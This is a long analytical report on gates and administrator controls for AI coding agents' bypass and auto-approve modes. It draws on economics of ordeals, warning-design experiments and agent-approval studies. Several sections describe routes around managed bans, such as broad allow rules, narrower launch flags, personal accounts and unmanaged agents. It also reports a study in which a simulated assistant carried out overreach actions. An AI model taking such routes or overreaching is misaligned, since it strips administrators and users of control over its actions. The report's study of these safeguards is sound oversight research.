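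Banning bypass mode also does not affect allow rules. Claude Code normally combines the organisation's allow rules with the user's own, so a developer who can't use bypass mode may save broad allow rules instead. To prevent this, the administrator has to use another setting that makes Claude Code apply only managed rules.

### GitHub's control of June 2026

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant that works inside VS Code and as a command-line tool, Copilot CLI. In June 2026 GitHub let companies ban bypass mode in both, as announced in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*. An administrator adds the ban to a settings file in a repository the company keeps for this purpose. Copilot automatically fetches the file for everyone with a Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise licence through the company.

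According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, the ban blocks the Copilot CLI launch options `--yolo` and `--allow-all` and the chat commands of the same names, but not narrower options such as `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths`. Judging by their names, the narrower options restore much of what the ban removes, so the ban mostly takes away a shortcut. Developers who read the documentation can still avoid many prompts, even if they don't understand the risks any better than those who know only `--yolo`and can't.

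GitHub's reference describes the ban as permanently turning off the global auto-approve setting in VS Code. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, however, the ban disables Allow all in the permissions menu, and a separate device policy controls the global setting. An administrator who wants both off should probably use both the ban and the device policy. Microsoft also recommends testing the policy with a harmless action it should block, because having a policy on the machine doesn't prove that every agent applies it.

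Users can still see Allow all in the menu, but they can't select it. The menu marks it "Disabled by policy" and adds an explanation. This is better than hiding the option, since a developer who finds it missing might assume something is broken and waste time trying to fix it.

Microsoft's device policy stops users from replacing global auto-approve with a long list of saved approvals, a workaround that Claude Code's ban on bypass mode leaves open. While the policy is in force, each approval applies only once, and VS Code ignores approvals that users saved earlier. Developers therefore see more prompts, including for commands they have already approved many times.

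The ban also affects other agents. VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents as alternatives to Copilot's own, but they can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. VS Code therefore disables them by default whenever any managed setting applies, even one unrelated to permissions. Developers can't re-enable these agents through their own settings and have to ask their IT team.

Since VS Code 1.147, administrators have been able to re-enable the Claude and Codex agents, but those sessions run without Copilot's managed rules on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers and plugins. The older "Local" way of running agents in VS Code, which Microsoft plans to remove by February 2027, doesn't enforce all of the rules either. A company that allows any of these agents might believe it has banned unsupervised work when the ban covers only one of several agents in VS Code.

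### Bans, required sandboxes and defaults

Codex administrators can set requirements, which limit the approval policies and sandbox modes users may choose, and defaults, which users can change. OpenAI automatically delivers requirements to people who sign in on a Business or Enterprise plan, and the requirements apply in the command line, the app and code editors. According to OpenAI's guide to team configuration, the interface prevents users from selecting a forbidden value. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that if a user's configuration conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to the nearest permitted value and notifies the user.

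The table shows how the three products support each kind of control.

| Product | Ban | Required sandbox | Managed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Separate bans on bypass mode and auto mode | Administrators can require one for commands and prevent startup without it | A starting mode, which a launch option can override for one session |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Separate bans on Allow all and Assisted permissions | Enforced in sessions that use Copilot's own agent | A starting mode, which users can change to any permitted one |
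| Codex | Any approval policy or sandbox mode missing from the permitted list | A permitted list without full access | A baseline, which users can change |

A ban removes a mode but doesn't make the remaining modes safe. A required sandbox lets the agent work without prompts but limits what it can access. A managed default changes the initial setting but lets people choose another.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how it combines these controls for its own staff. Its requirements permit only the read-only and workspace sandbox modes, so nobody can choose full access. Auto-review is set in the ordinary configuration file rather than in the requirements. OpenAI lets the agent reach some internet addresses freely, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The requirements in the published examples limit where the agent can act, but they don't restrict approval policies, which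 determine how often it asks for approval.

Administrators who require Claude Code's sandbox need to configure it carefully. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the administrator has also set Claude Code to exit. By default, commands inside the sandbox can read most of the machine, including files that hold credentials. Developers can also list commands in their own settings to run outside the sandbox. Administrators can't lock that list through managed settings, although the listed commands still go through the usual permission checks. Anthropic describes the list as a convenience, not a security boundary.

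Administrators can also use their controls to loosen restrictions. Microsoft lets them set new sessions to start in "Allow all" mode. In Claude Code, an organisation can make bypass mode the default and accept the warning in advance, so its developers could start in bypass mode without having chosen it.

### Who should make the decision

The best argument for letting an administrator decide is that an agent's mistakes often harm people other than the user. An agent with a developer's credentials can damage a shared server or leak customers' data. An administrator is also more likely to know which systems those credentials give access to and what has gone wrong in other teams. Administrators decide in advance, rather than when repeated prompts are interrupting someone's work. They can also learn from results. OpenAI, for example, uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or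 interrupts Codex and where its settings need adjusting.

But an administrator usually knows less about the task than the user does. A company that forbids full access in Codex everywhere blocks it even in the containers where OpenAI recommends it, so the rule stops some careful users as well as careless ones. Administrators may also have an incentive to be too strict, since people tend to blame them for an accident but not for the many hours users lose to unnecessary prompts.

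Team-level exceptions help with this. GitHub lets administrators override some managed settings for specific teams, and OpenAI tests different configurations by team, user group and environment. Someone still has to know which teams need an exception, and a developer with an unusual task has to be willing to ask for one.

A required sandbox is probably the best control for administrators, because they are well placed to know what a machine can reach. Whether a prompt is useful depends more on the task, which the developer can usually judge better. Configuring a sandbox also takes some knowledge of the task, since an agent needs access to the right package server to finish its work.

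A ban applies to informed and uninformed users alike, but only determined users look for a way around it. They may save broader allow rules, find a launch option that the ban omits, or use another tool on a personal account. Those who switch to a personal account may also disappear from the company's logs, so an administrator could see use of bypass mode fall to zero while some of it continued elsewhere.

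## What theory predicts about who passes a gate

A developer who quits Claude Code and restarts it with a longer launch option makes a small effort now to avoid prompts in later sessions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often they expect to use bypass mode, how much it saves them and how dangerous they think it is. Simple algebra shows that a harder gate may not leave a better-informed group of users.

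### The threshold

Suppose a user expects to run N sessions in bypass mode. Each session saves them b in time and annoyance. They believe each session also carries an expected loss of r, which is the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability. The gate costs c, once. The user passes if

N × (b − r) > c

Someone who thinks r is larger than b never passes, even if the gate adds no friction. Everyone else needs at least c / (b − r) sessions for passing to be worthwhile. Raising c raises that minimum, so a one-time gate turns away light users first. They also have the fewest sessions in which something could go wrong.

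Solving the same inequality for r gives r < b − c/N. As c rises, a user has to think the mode is safer before they will go through the gate. Among people with equal N and b, those who pass are therefore the ones with the lowest estimates of the danger. Some have a low estimate because they work in a well-built container and others because they have never thought about the danger, and c is the same for both groups.

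If users instead face friction equivalent to k in every session, they pass when b − r − k is above zero. N drops out, so light and heavy users face the same test, although people who underestimate r are still more likely to pass. Users can also decide separately each time. If k is equivalent to $1, someone might turn the mode on for a long job that saves them $10 and leave it off for a quick fix that saves 50 cents. Gemini CLI adds this kind of friction by requiring users to name `yolo` mode at every launch, but a heavy user can write a shortcut for the command once and avoid almost all of the effort afterwards.

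### Four users

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and don't estimate what any real tool saves or costs.

Let b be $2 and the true expected loss be $1.50 per session, so the mode is worth $0.50 per session. Informed users know the true expected loss, while uninformed users believe it is $0.10. Light users have 2 sessions left and heavy users have 100.

| User | Value they expect, before the gate | True value, before the gate |
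|---|---|---|
| Informed, light | 2 × $0.50 = $1 | $1 |
| Uninformed, light | 2 × $1.90 = $3.80 | $1 |
| Informed, heavy | 100 × $0.50 = $50 | $50 |
| Uninformed, heavy | 100 × $1.90 = $190 | $50 |

At c = $5, both heavy users pass and both light users stop. The gate halves the number of users but only reduces sessions from 204 to 200. A vendor could report either figure as the gate's effect on uptake. Half the remaining users are informed, the same share as before.

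At c = $60, only the uninformed heavy user passes. This gate cuts sessions by about half, and everyone left is wrong about the risk. They would also have been better off keeping the prompts, because passing the gate costs them $60 and auto-approve is worth $50 to them.

Even a $2 gate can do harm, because it stops only the informed light user and so lowers the informed share of those who pass to a third. No value of c raises that share above half, because an uninformed user always expects more benefit from the mode than an informed user with the same number of sessions.

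That result depends on knowledge and heavy use being unrelated. If instead 80% of heavy users and only 20% of light users are informed, and there are equal numbers of each, the $5 gate raises the informed share of those who pass from 50% to 80% without teaching anyone anything. Practice might well make heavy users better informed, though it might also make them complacent. The algebra can't settle which, but the usage data discussed later provide some evidence.

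For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, ten seconds spent accepting an acknowledgement dialog costs about 17 cents, which wouldn't stop any of the four users in the example. If such a dialog turns people away, it must either change what they believe or be a small hassle that they dislike more than the lost seconds would suggest.

### Costs that deter, inform or confine

Raising c only deters users from passing the gate. A gate can also make the user's estimate of r more accurate, or reduce the true loss by confining the agent.

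Suppose the $5 gate includes a warning that convinces everyone of the true figure, $1.50. Both heavy users still pass and both light users still stop. The usage figures are the same as with no warning, but every remaining user is now informed. With the same warning on a $60 gate, nobody passes.

The warning helps by changing what people do next. Suppose a container costs $20 to set up and cuts the true expected loss to $0.10 a session. An informed heavy user would build one without being required to, because it saves them $140 in expected losses. An uninformed heavy user expects to lose only $10 over 100 sessions without a container, so they won't think one is worth $20 until someone corrects that belief.

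The container also makes the result at $60 less bleak, since that result assumed users had no way to make the mode safer. An informed heavy user who can build a container expects to gain $190 from the mode after losses, then pays $20 for the container and $60 for the gate, leaving $110. So a high gate deters informed users mainly where isolation is unavailable or expensive.

If the gate requires the container instead of the fee and the warning, both heavy users expect to gain $170 after paying for the container, so both pass. The uninformed user still believes that bypass mode on a bare laptop would lose only $0.10 a session, and may resent the requirement. However, that user's true expected loss over 100 sessions falls from $150 to $10, and their true net gain is $170, compared with $45 at the $5 gate. The container protects them whether or not they think they need it, which is the best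 theoretical argument for gates that confine the agent.

The next table compares the gates for one user of each type.

| Gate | Who passes | Informed share | True expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 50% | $306 |
| $2 | Both heavy users, uninformed light user | 33% | $303 |
| $5 | Both heavy users | 50% | $300 |
| $60, no container available | Uninformed heavy user | 0% | $150 |
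| $5 with a perfect warning | Both heavy users | 100% | $300, or $20 if they then build containers |
| Required $20 container | Both heavy users | 50% | $20 |

Light users still would not pass under the container rule, because they would pay $20 for setup to avoid $2.80 in losses. If setup cost less than $3.80, all four would pass, which is the argument for packaged sandboxes like Docker's.

The $0.10 figure also assumes that the container holds no live credentials, since much of the original $1.50 would remain if it did.

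Suppose that, in addition to the user's own losses, each session carries $1 of expected loss for colleagues. The mode now costs $2.50 for every $2 it saves, but an informed user who counts only their own losses still passes the $5 gate. A warning about the user's own risk won't change that. A container might help if it limits what the agent can do to shared systems, and so might an administrator who counts colleagues' losses.

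Broad allow rules also limit what a higher gate can achieve. If saving such a rule takes $3 of effort, a heavy user will save one whenever passing the gate takes more. Raising the gate from $5 to $60 would then have no effect on the amount of unsupervised work.

### Ordeals

Economists have studied a similar problem in welfare programmes, where officials often can't observe who needs help. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a burden with no other use, which they called an ordeal, could discourage applicants who would benefit less. In their example, one person would get 100 units of benefit from a payment and another would get 10. If qualifying imposes a burden on each of them equal to losing 11 units of benefit, only the first applies. Tedious forms and long queues might work this way.

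Wasting people's time can be worthwhile in this theory because it protects the budget. Nichols and Zeckhauser give a related example in which the government limits how much a recipient may earn. The limit hurts the recipient a little, but it makes posing as poor much less attractive to a high earner. The government can then raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 units without attracting impostors, and the recipient ends up better off. This works only if the burden hurts impostors substantially more than it hurts the intended recipients.

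Behavioural economists doubt that real burdens meet this condition. Poor people are often distracted by urgent problems, so a complicated form may keep those who need the money most from getting it. In *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues divide the burdens of dealing with public services into learning, compliance and psychological costs, and argue that they are an important source of inequality. Having to learn about a programme is one of the obstacles in that setting, but learning is much of what one would want a user to do at a gate on bypass mode.

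### Three field tests

The most favourable evidence for burdens comes from Indonesia, where Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2016) worked with the government to randomise how 400 villages enrolled households in a cash programme for the very poor. In half the villages, officials listed candidates, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed a test based on their possessions. In the others, people had to travel up to a few kilometres and queue to take the same test.

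Where people had to apply, the households that received money consumed 21% less per person than where they didn't. The very poorest were also twice as likely to receive benefits, although only about 60% of them applied. But placing the registration site further away reduced applications among both rich and poor and did not improve sorting. In a 2013 draft, Alatas and colleagues also reported no improvement from requiring both spouses to attend.

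Their statistical model explains why a small burden worked and a bigger one didn't help. Better-off households expected to fail the test, so even a short trip wasn't worth making. Once they had dropped out, a longer trip mostly discouraged people with a real chance of qualifying. The sorting came from combining a small burden with a test that better-off households could predict they would fail.

In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) found the opposite in the United States. They studied closures of Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs a few years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified.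 Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of removing burdens. They randomly divided about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over, who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it, into three groups. One received nothing, one received a letter about the programme, and one received a letter and an offer of help by phone with the application. Nine months later, 6%, 11% and 18% had enrolled, respectively. As the theory of ordeals predicts, the people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. They were healthier and qualified for smaller payments.

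These studies disagree partly because they involved different burdens. A trip and a queue mainly take time, which may be worth more to someone with a higher wage. When an office closes, people lose help with paperwork, which is worse for those who find paperwork hard. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the theory of ordeals gives the opposite prediction when the burden is mental effort instead of time. Even a burden of time needn't fall harder on the rich, who may have a faster way to travel.

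The studies also differed in who was on the verge of applying. The Pennsylvanians had already failed to enrol, and about 70% of those who got a letter never called. Those who didn't call looked needier than those who did, so different outreach might have brought in a needier group. The studies also measured need differently, using household consumption in Indonesia, the official disability standard in the closures study, and health and benefit size in Pennsylvania. In the lecture slides *Redistribution*, Finkelstein (2024) calls the theory "inconclusive" and the evidence relatively scarce.

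In the American studies, people reacted to hassles more strongly than the time involved would suggest. After an office closed, the wait at the nearest open one rose by about five minutes and the drive by about ten. Deshpande and Li calculate that applicants on the margin behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour. Finkelstein estimates that if the Pennsylvanians had understood their chances correctly, only an implausibly large hidden cost, around $3,000, could explain why so many didn't apply, so mistaken beliefs are a likelier explanation. A ten-second dialog could therefore deter more people than its 17-cent cost implies, although developers at work may react differently from people seeking benefits.

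Finkelstein's slides also cover recertification, in which recipients must periodically prove that they still qualify. She cites research by Homonoff and Somerville in which most people who failed to recertify for food assistance soon enrolled again. If acceptances of bypass mode expired every few months, many users might likewise click through the dialog again without reconsidering.

### Why a gate is a different problem

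An ordeal is meant to identify need. *Bad Bets, Bad Apples, or Bad Policy?*, the page for an Oxford seminar on the subject, describes applicants as revealing their needs through persistence. Someone who persists with a long application probably wants the money badly, just as a developer who persists with a gate probably wants bypass mode badly. But the developer's persistence is little evidence that they understand the mode or have a safe place to run it.

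In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the intended recipient values the payment at 100 units and the impostor values it at 10, so any burden between those figures screens out only the impostor. In the worked example, the informed heavy user values bypass mode at $50 and the uninformed heavy user values it at $190. Any burden between those figures wrongly screens out the informed user, unless that user can make the mode safer.

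The Indonesian result is also hard to apply to bypass mode. Better-off households could guess that they would fail the test because they knew roughly how well off they were, but users who underestimate the danger of bypass mode don't know that they do. Most gates on bypass mode also have no test, since anyone who clicks "accept" gets through.

Turning someone away from bypass mode also doesn't improve it for the people who remain, whereas keeping impostors out of a welfare programme with a limited budget can help the other recipients. A burden that neither teaches nor protects is therefore harder to justify at a gate than in such a programme. It could still help people for whom the mode isn't worth the risk, but it mostly deters those with less to lose. If the true loss in the worked example were $2.50 a session, a $5 gate would save the uninformed light user $1. The uninformed heavy user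 would pass anyway and lose $50, plus the $5.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model is the closest to the gate problem because it allows for mistaken beliefs. They show that when people make mistakes, a programme that reaches needier people doesn't necessarily do more good. The result also depends on how mistaken different people are and on the costs they impose on others. The Pennsylvanians they studied seem to have underestimated the benefits of applying and wrongly decided not to, and burdens make that mistake worse. Users who underestimate the danger of bypass mode make the opposite mistake by turning it on when they shouldn't, and correcting their beliefs does more good than adding friction for everyone.

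Mental effort might sort users well at a gate, although it sorted people badly in the disability programme. Suppose the tool asked whether a short list of allow rules limits what the agent can do in bypass mode. A user who knows that it doesn't could answer in seconds. Others would have to find out, and would be better informed by the time they passed. For effort alone to separate the two heavy users, answering would have to take effort worth more than $190 to the uninformed one and less than $50 to the informed one. That is unrealistic, so most of the question's value would come from teaching users. Even that value would fade once people began copying the answer from a forum. Copying a container's configuration from a forum is less of a problem, because the user still ends up with a container.

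## What controlled experiments show about warnings and deliberate choices

No published experiment seems to have varied the steps required to turn on an auto-approve mode, for instance by showing some developers a warning first, making others set up a container, and giving the rest immediate access. The closest thing to a check is a literature review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which covered 59 papers and 21 agent products up to April 2026. Fifteen of the products prompt users to approve individual actions, but only five of the papers deal with such approvals. The review did not search specifically for experiments on opt-in steps, and someone may have run one since.

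The evidence below is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from studies of web browsers and simulated dialogs, and the rest from two 2026 experiments on approving an agent's actions.

### Chrome's certificate warning

When a browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right website, it stops loading the page and shows a warning that the user can heed or override. Google redesigned Chrome's warning in 2014. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues measured separately whether people understood the warning and whether they heeded it.

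To test understanding, researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each showing the text of a browser's warning in a plain layout. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, not that the computer might get malware. With Chrome's old text, 38% answered correctly. With the new, simpler text, 49% did, which is about what random guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements, with either text, and most thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

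To test behaviour, the researchers showed different warnings at random to people using pre-release versions of Chrome.

| Text | Design | Share heeded | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link labelled "Advanced". The new wording alone improved understanding a little and changed behaviour by about one percentage point, while adding the new design changed behaviour by 26 points. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

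A vendor could probably reduce uptake of bypass mode in the same way, by making the "accept" link dull grey and the "go back" button bright, but its users would understand the mode no better. A fall in uptake after a redesign is therefore poor evidence that the users who still enable the mode are better informed.

It isn't evidence that they are worse informed either. The surveys and the warnings went to different people, so the experiment can't show whether those who turned back were the confused ones. Some were probably right to want to continue, since misconfigured websites often trigger this warning when there is no attack. Others may not have found the link to continue, although Felt and colleagues watched Chrome's help forum for complaints about that and saw none.

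An earlier experiment, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), recorded responses to 130,754 Chrome warnings in seven versions. Three versions imitated the Firefox warning, where the user has to click "I Understand the Risks" before the button to proceed appears. Of the people who made the first click, 98% made the second. The real Firefox warning had a third step, a pop-up with more technical information, which turned back 15% of the people who reached it, according to browser telemetry in Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland*. The Chrome experiment also tested a picture of a stern policeman, which had no useful effect.

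So once people have started opting in, another easy click hardly affects whether they finish. This makes the ChatGPT desktop app's two steps, a switch in the settings and then a menu choice, seem less of a deterrent than they sound. The second step may still prevent accidents, but it probably won't persuade many people to leave auto-approve off.

### Making people look at the part that matters

Researchers distinguish passive warnings, which let the user carry on, from active ones, which interrupt. Active warnings can still fail. In 2008 Egelman and colleagues sent laboratory participants a phishing email that triggered a full warning page in the browser. Many fell for the scam anyway, partly because they were used to browser warnings (recounted in Busse, Fahl and colleagues, *Replication*, 2019).

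Some of the dialogs that Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested in *Your Attention Please* (2013) kept the risky button disabled until the user had waited or had interacted with the one piece of information that mattered.

Researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to review browser games. One game appeared to need a plugin, and 2,277 participants reached the dialog asking whether to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list. Anyone who had installed the suspicious "Miicr0s0ft" plugin and couldn't identify its publisher counted as uninformed.

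The table gives results for five of the twelve designs, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Design | Installed the suspicious plugin | Informed share of those installers | Installed the genuine plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 17% | 63% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 39% | 19% | 65% |
| User must swipe the mouse across the name | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Animated highlight and five-second wait | 31% | 53% | 60% |
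| User must retype the name | 32% | 74% | 60% |

This is the best evidence on whether friction can change which people go ahead, as well as how many. The yellow highlighting cut suspicious installations by about a third, but the people who still installed were hardly better informed than those who installed without it. Retyping cut suspicious installations by about half, and three-quarters of the people who went ahead knew whose software it was. It barely reduced installations of the genuine plugin, so most people weren't giving up just because typing was a nuisance.

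Retyping also increased the number of participants who knowingly installed from "Miicr0s0ft", from about 10 of every 100 with the ordinary dialog to 24. Because the dialogs were assigned at random, retyping could not have raised that number only by turning people away. Some participants must have learned the name from typing it and installed anyway.

In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They knew a relevant fact but were wrong about what would limit the damage, so they wouldn't count as informed under this report's definition for bypass mode. One version of the dialog told users that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. Of the 93 people who saw it, 3 knowingly installed the suspicious plugin, compared with 9 of the 87 who saw the ordinary dialog. Those numbers are too small to prove much,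 but they suggest that a warning should correct users' false sense of protection as well as describe the danger.

The second experiment is less encouraging. In it, 573 people saw a dialog requesting either a harmless permission for a game or access to every file on the computer. Retyping cut dangerous grants from 51% to 7%, but it also cut harmless ones from 57% to 23%. Doubling an enforced wait from five seconds to ten reduced harmless grants about as much as dangerous ones. Most groups had fewer than 40 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the extra five seconds seem to have deterred people from granting either request, as c does in the earlier algebra, without helping them tell the two apart.

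### Repetition, and warnings that look like other dialogs

In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 872 people to dismiss the same dialog repeatedly by clicking "yes". After a number of repetitions, at least 22 for most people, a line of text in the dialog changed to an instruction to click "no" and finish early. Only 14% noticed the change the first time it appeared in the ordinary dialog, and 15% did when the line was highlighted in yellow. When people had to retype the line, 73% noticed. The highlighting had worked well for people who saw it once, but it made almost no difference after repetition.

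In *Harder to Ignore?*, the same team, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, then varied the number of repetitions. When nothing drew attention to the text, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third of its starting level. The two designs that made people interact with the text, retyping and swiping, remained effective despite the repetition. People got quicker at swiping, but retyping stayed slow.

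These participants had nothing to lose by clicking the wrong button. Busse and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,236 people who built up a small bonus as they clicked and lost all of it if they missed the warning that mattered, though everyone received the full amount in the end. With money at stake, participants made significantly fewer mistakes, and those who lost the bonus paid a little more attention for a while. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how careless people are when their own files are at risk.

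Habituation, the tuning-out that comes with repetition, can affect even a dialog that appears only once. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, having dismissed a routine notification after each of the previous fourteen. The second group paid less attention to the warning and was less likely to heed it, although they had never seen it before. The effect was larger when the warning looked more like the notifications. To check that people weren't just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead.

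Developers often want bypass mode because they have answered too many approval prompts. If the dialog that enables it resembles those prompts, they may dismiss it out of habit. A different layout would help, and a different way of responding might too. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) summarises a longer study in which changing a warning's appearance also helped.

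### How long an acceptance should last

Claude Code saves the answer to its bypass warning indefinitely. Chrome used to discard a warning override when the browser closed. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt tested whether Chrome should keep overrides for longer. They randomly assigned users to one of six expiry rules and recorded 1,614,542 warnings.

Their most useful measure here is the "regret rate", the share of people who turned back when a warning they had overridden reappeared after the override expired. The rate was 16% when overrides ended with the browser session, 21% when they lasted a week and 26% when they lasted three months. Some of these people may only have been distracted the second time, so the rate may overstate how many regretted their first choice.

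Most people whose override had expired chose to proceed again, as with recertification for food assistance. But about a quarter of those asked after three months didn't. A similar effect for bypass mode would be a decent benefit from one extra dialog. Asking every day would probably achieve less, because it would annoy people and train them to dismiss the warning.

In the study, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 56% with the shortest expiry rule to 75% with the longest, but some of that rise could occur without anyone behaving differently. Suppose one person visits a site every day for a week and overrides every warning, while three others each see one warning and turn back. People heed three of ten warnings if Chrome shows the warning daily, but three of four if it stores the override for a week. A vendor reporting that "most users decline" would need to say whether it was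 counting people or dialogs.

In surveys after Google adopted the one-week rule, 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember their choice. People who accept the bypass warning may also be unsure whether they are agreeing to it for one session or all sessions.

### Approving an agent's commands

The largest experiment on approval prompts in an agent tool is the one Anthropic published in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

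The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier missed, so adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Neither caught the remaining 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it swapped in the dangerous command at a random point, and people in long sessions may differ from people in short ones. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved them. They may have been in the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work,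 or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the classifier and wanted to justify the new default. It also didn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, which is why Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also measured installations of the genuine plugin. Better conditions for the humans probably wouldn't close a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but developers guarding their own production database might do much better than these testers.

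The experiment tests approval prompts rather than gates, since nobody in it chose a mode, but its results help show what a gate is worth. Out of 100 dangerous commands like these, 100 would run in a mode with no checks, about 86 with a tester asked to approve each one, and 11 with the classifier. A gate that moved someone from bypass mode to Manual mode would therefore stop about 14 of them, while one that moved the same person to auto mode would stop 89. The value of a gate thus depends heavily on which mode people use after declining. Claude Code's bypass dialog doesn't move them to either mode, because declining closes the program.

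### Rules written in advance

If people are bad at judging commands one by one, they might do better by thinking carefully beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

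One group approved or denied every action. In another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The last group started by writing a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote rules got the least protection. Their assistant carried out 60% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% for people who had to approve each action and 46% for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32). The gap between writing rules and using the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

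The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant asked. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions it asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing useful, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

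Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, Yan's AI reviewer could refer an action to the user but couldn't block it. It referred all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones, and users then approved nearly half of the overreach actions. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but also the three necessary actions.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Perhaps the set-up made them feel they had already dealt with safety, but the study can't show that. The three designs also differed in several ways, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, though the result was similar without them. A bigger limitation is that nobody's money or messages were at stake, and a developer configuring a real project may write better rules.

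Even so, the study is a reason for caution about gates that demand careful set-up, such as requiring users to write a permission policy before auto-approve starts. A vendor might expect the effort to make users think, but Yan's participants made the effort and still postponed the decision. The 16 "never" rules did work, automatically blocking 31 overreach actions. Set-up seems to protect people when it imposes a lasting limit, as a container does.

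### Applying this to a gate met once

The results on first encounters apply best to an opt-in dialog for auto-approve, which appears once. Chrome's certificate warning is more like this dialog than it seems, because most users see the warning once a month or less, and the effect of its redesign didn't fade. The steep decline over 50 prompts doesn't apply directly to a one-time dialog, although the habit of dismissing prompts can carry over to it.

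A browser warning, however, interrupts someone who was only trying to open a page. A developer who sees Claude Code's bypass dialog has usually just typed `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and so is more like the Firefox-style users who had already made the first click. The dialog will probably deter a much smaller share of these developers than Chrome's redesign did of its users. If the gate deters many people, it is likely to do so earlier, when they read the option's name or find that they have to restart.

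Fewer than a quarter of the participants in the plugin experiments knew any programming. Developers should find a technical warning easier to understand, but they may also be more confident that they can ignore it.

Retyping worked in the plugin experiment because the publisher's name was the clue. The bypass dialog has no such clue, since it shows the same general warning to someone in an empty container and someone on a laptop full of passwords. Making them type "I accept" would slow them down without giving them any new information. The dialog would be closer to what Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested if it listed what the current session could reach, such as the home folder or a production access key, and made the user type the most dangerous item.

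## What usage data show about uptake and about who passes

None of those experiments counted how many developers turn on bypass mode in their own work. Anthropic has published such figures for Claude Code in June 2026. At that time, the launch option, the warning and the root check were in place, and new sessions still started in Manual mode by default.

### Claude Code before the change of default

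According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so the gates hadn't made the mode rare. How much they reduced its use is unknown, because there is no usage figure for Claude Code without them.

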